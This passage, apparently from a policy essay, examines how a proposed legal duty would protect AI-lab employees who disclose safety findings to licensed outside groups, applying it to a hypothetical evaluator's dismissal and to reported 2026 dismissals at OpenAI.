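The evaluator now knows the exact accusation and can answer it, whereas Tomek Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only orally. The evaluator can ask a judge for a temporary order to keep the job and ask the outside researcher for notes of the conversation. The regulator can ask the company whether it has fixed the monitoring system.

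If the notes show that the two discussed only the monitoring problem, the evaluator should win, and the equity will keep vesting. If they also discussed how the company stores its weights, the company can dismiss the evaluator if it proves it would have done so for that disclosure alone. A rule that protected every disclosure to an outsider would make it very hard to punish a genuine leak.

In OpenAI's 2026 dismissals, the duty would have protected Korbak's discussions with METR about safety findings if METR had held a licence. It would not have covered the reported Signal chats with a researcher at Redwood unless Redwood had also held one. Jasmine Wang would have received written reasons and time to answer them, but the duty does not protect access to an executive's email, which was the subject of her dispute.

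Charlie Bullock's doubt about protecting disclosures to outside safety groups would still partly apply, because a licensed group could still leak confidential information. Developers might respond by letting fewer employees see sensitive test results, leaving fewer people able to write a dissent. The auditor could check for this by comparing the list of people who ran the tests with the list of those who saw the results.
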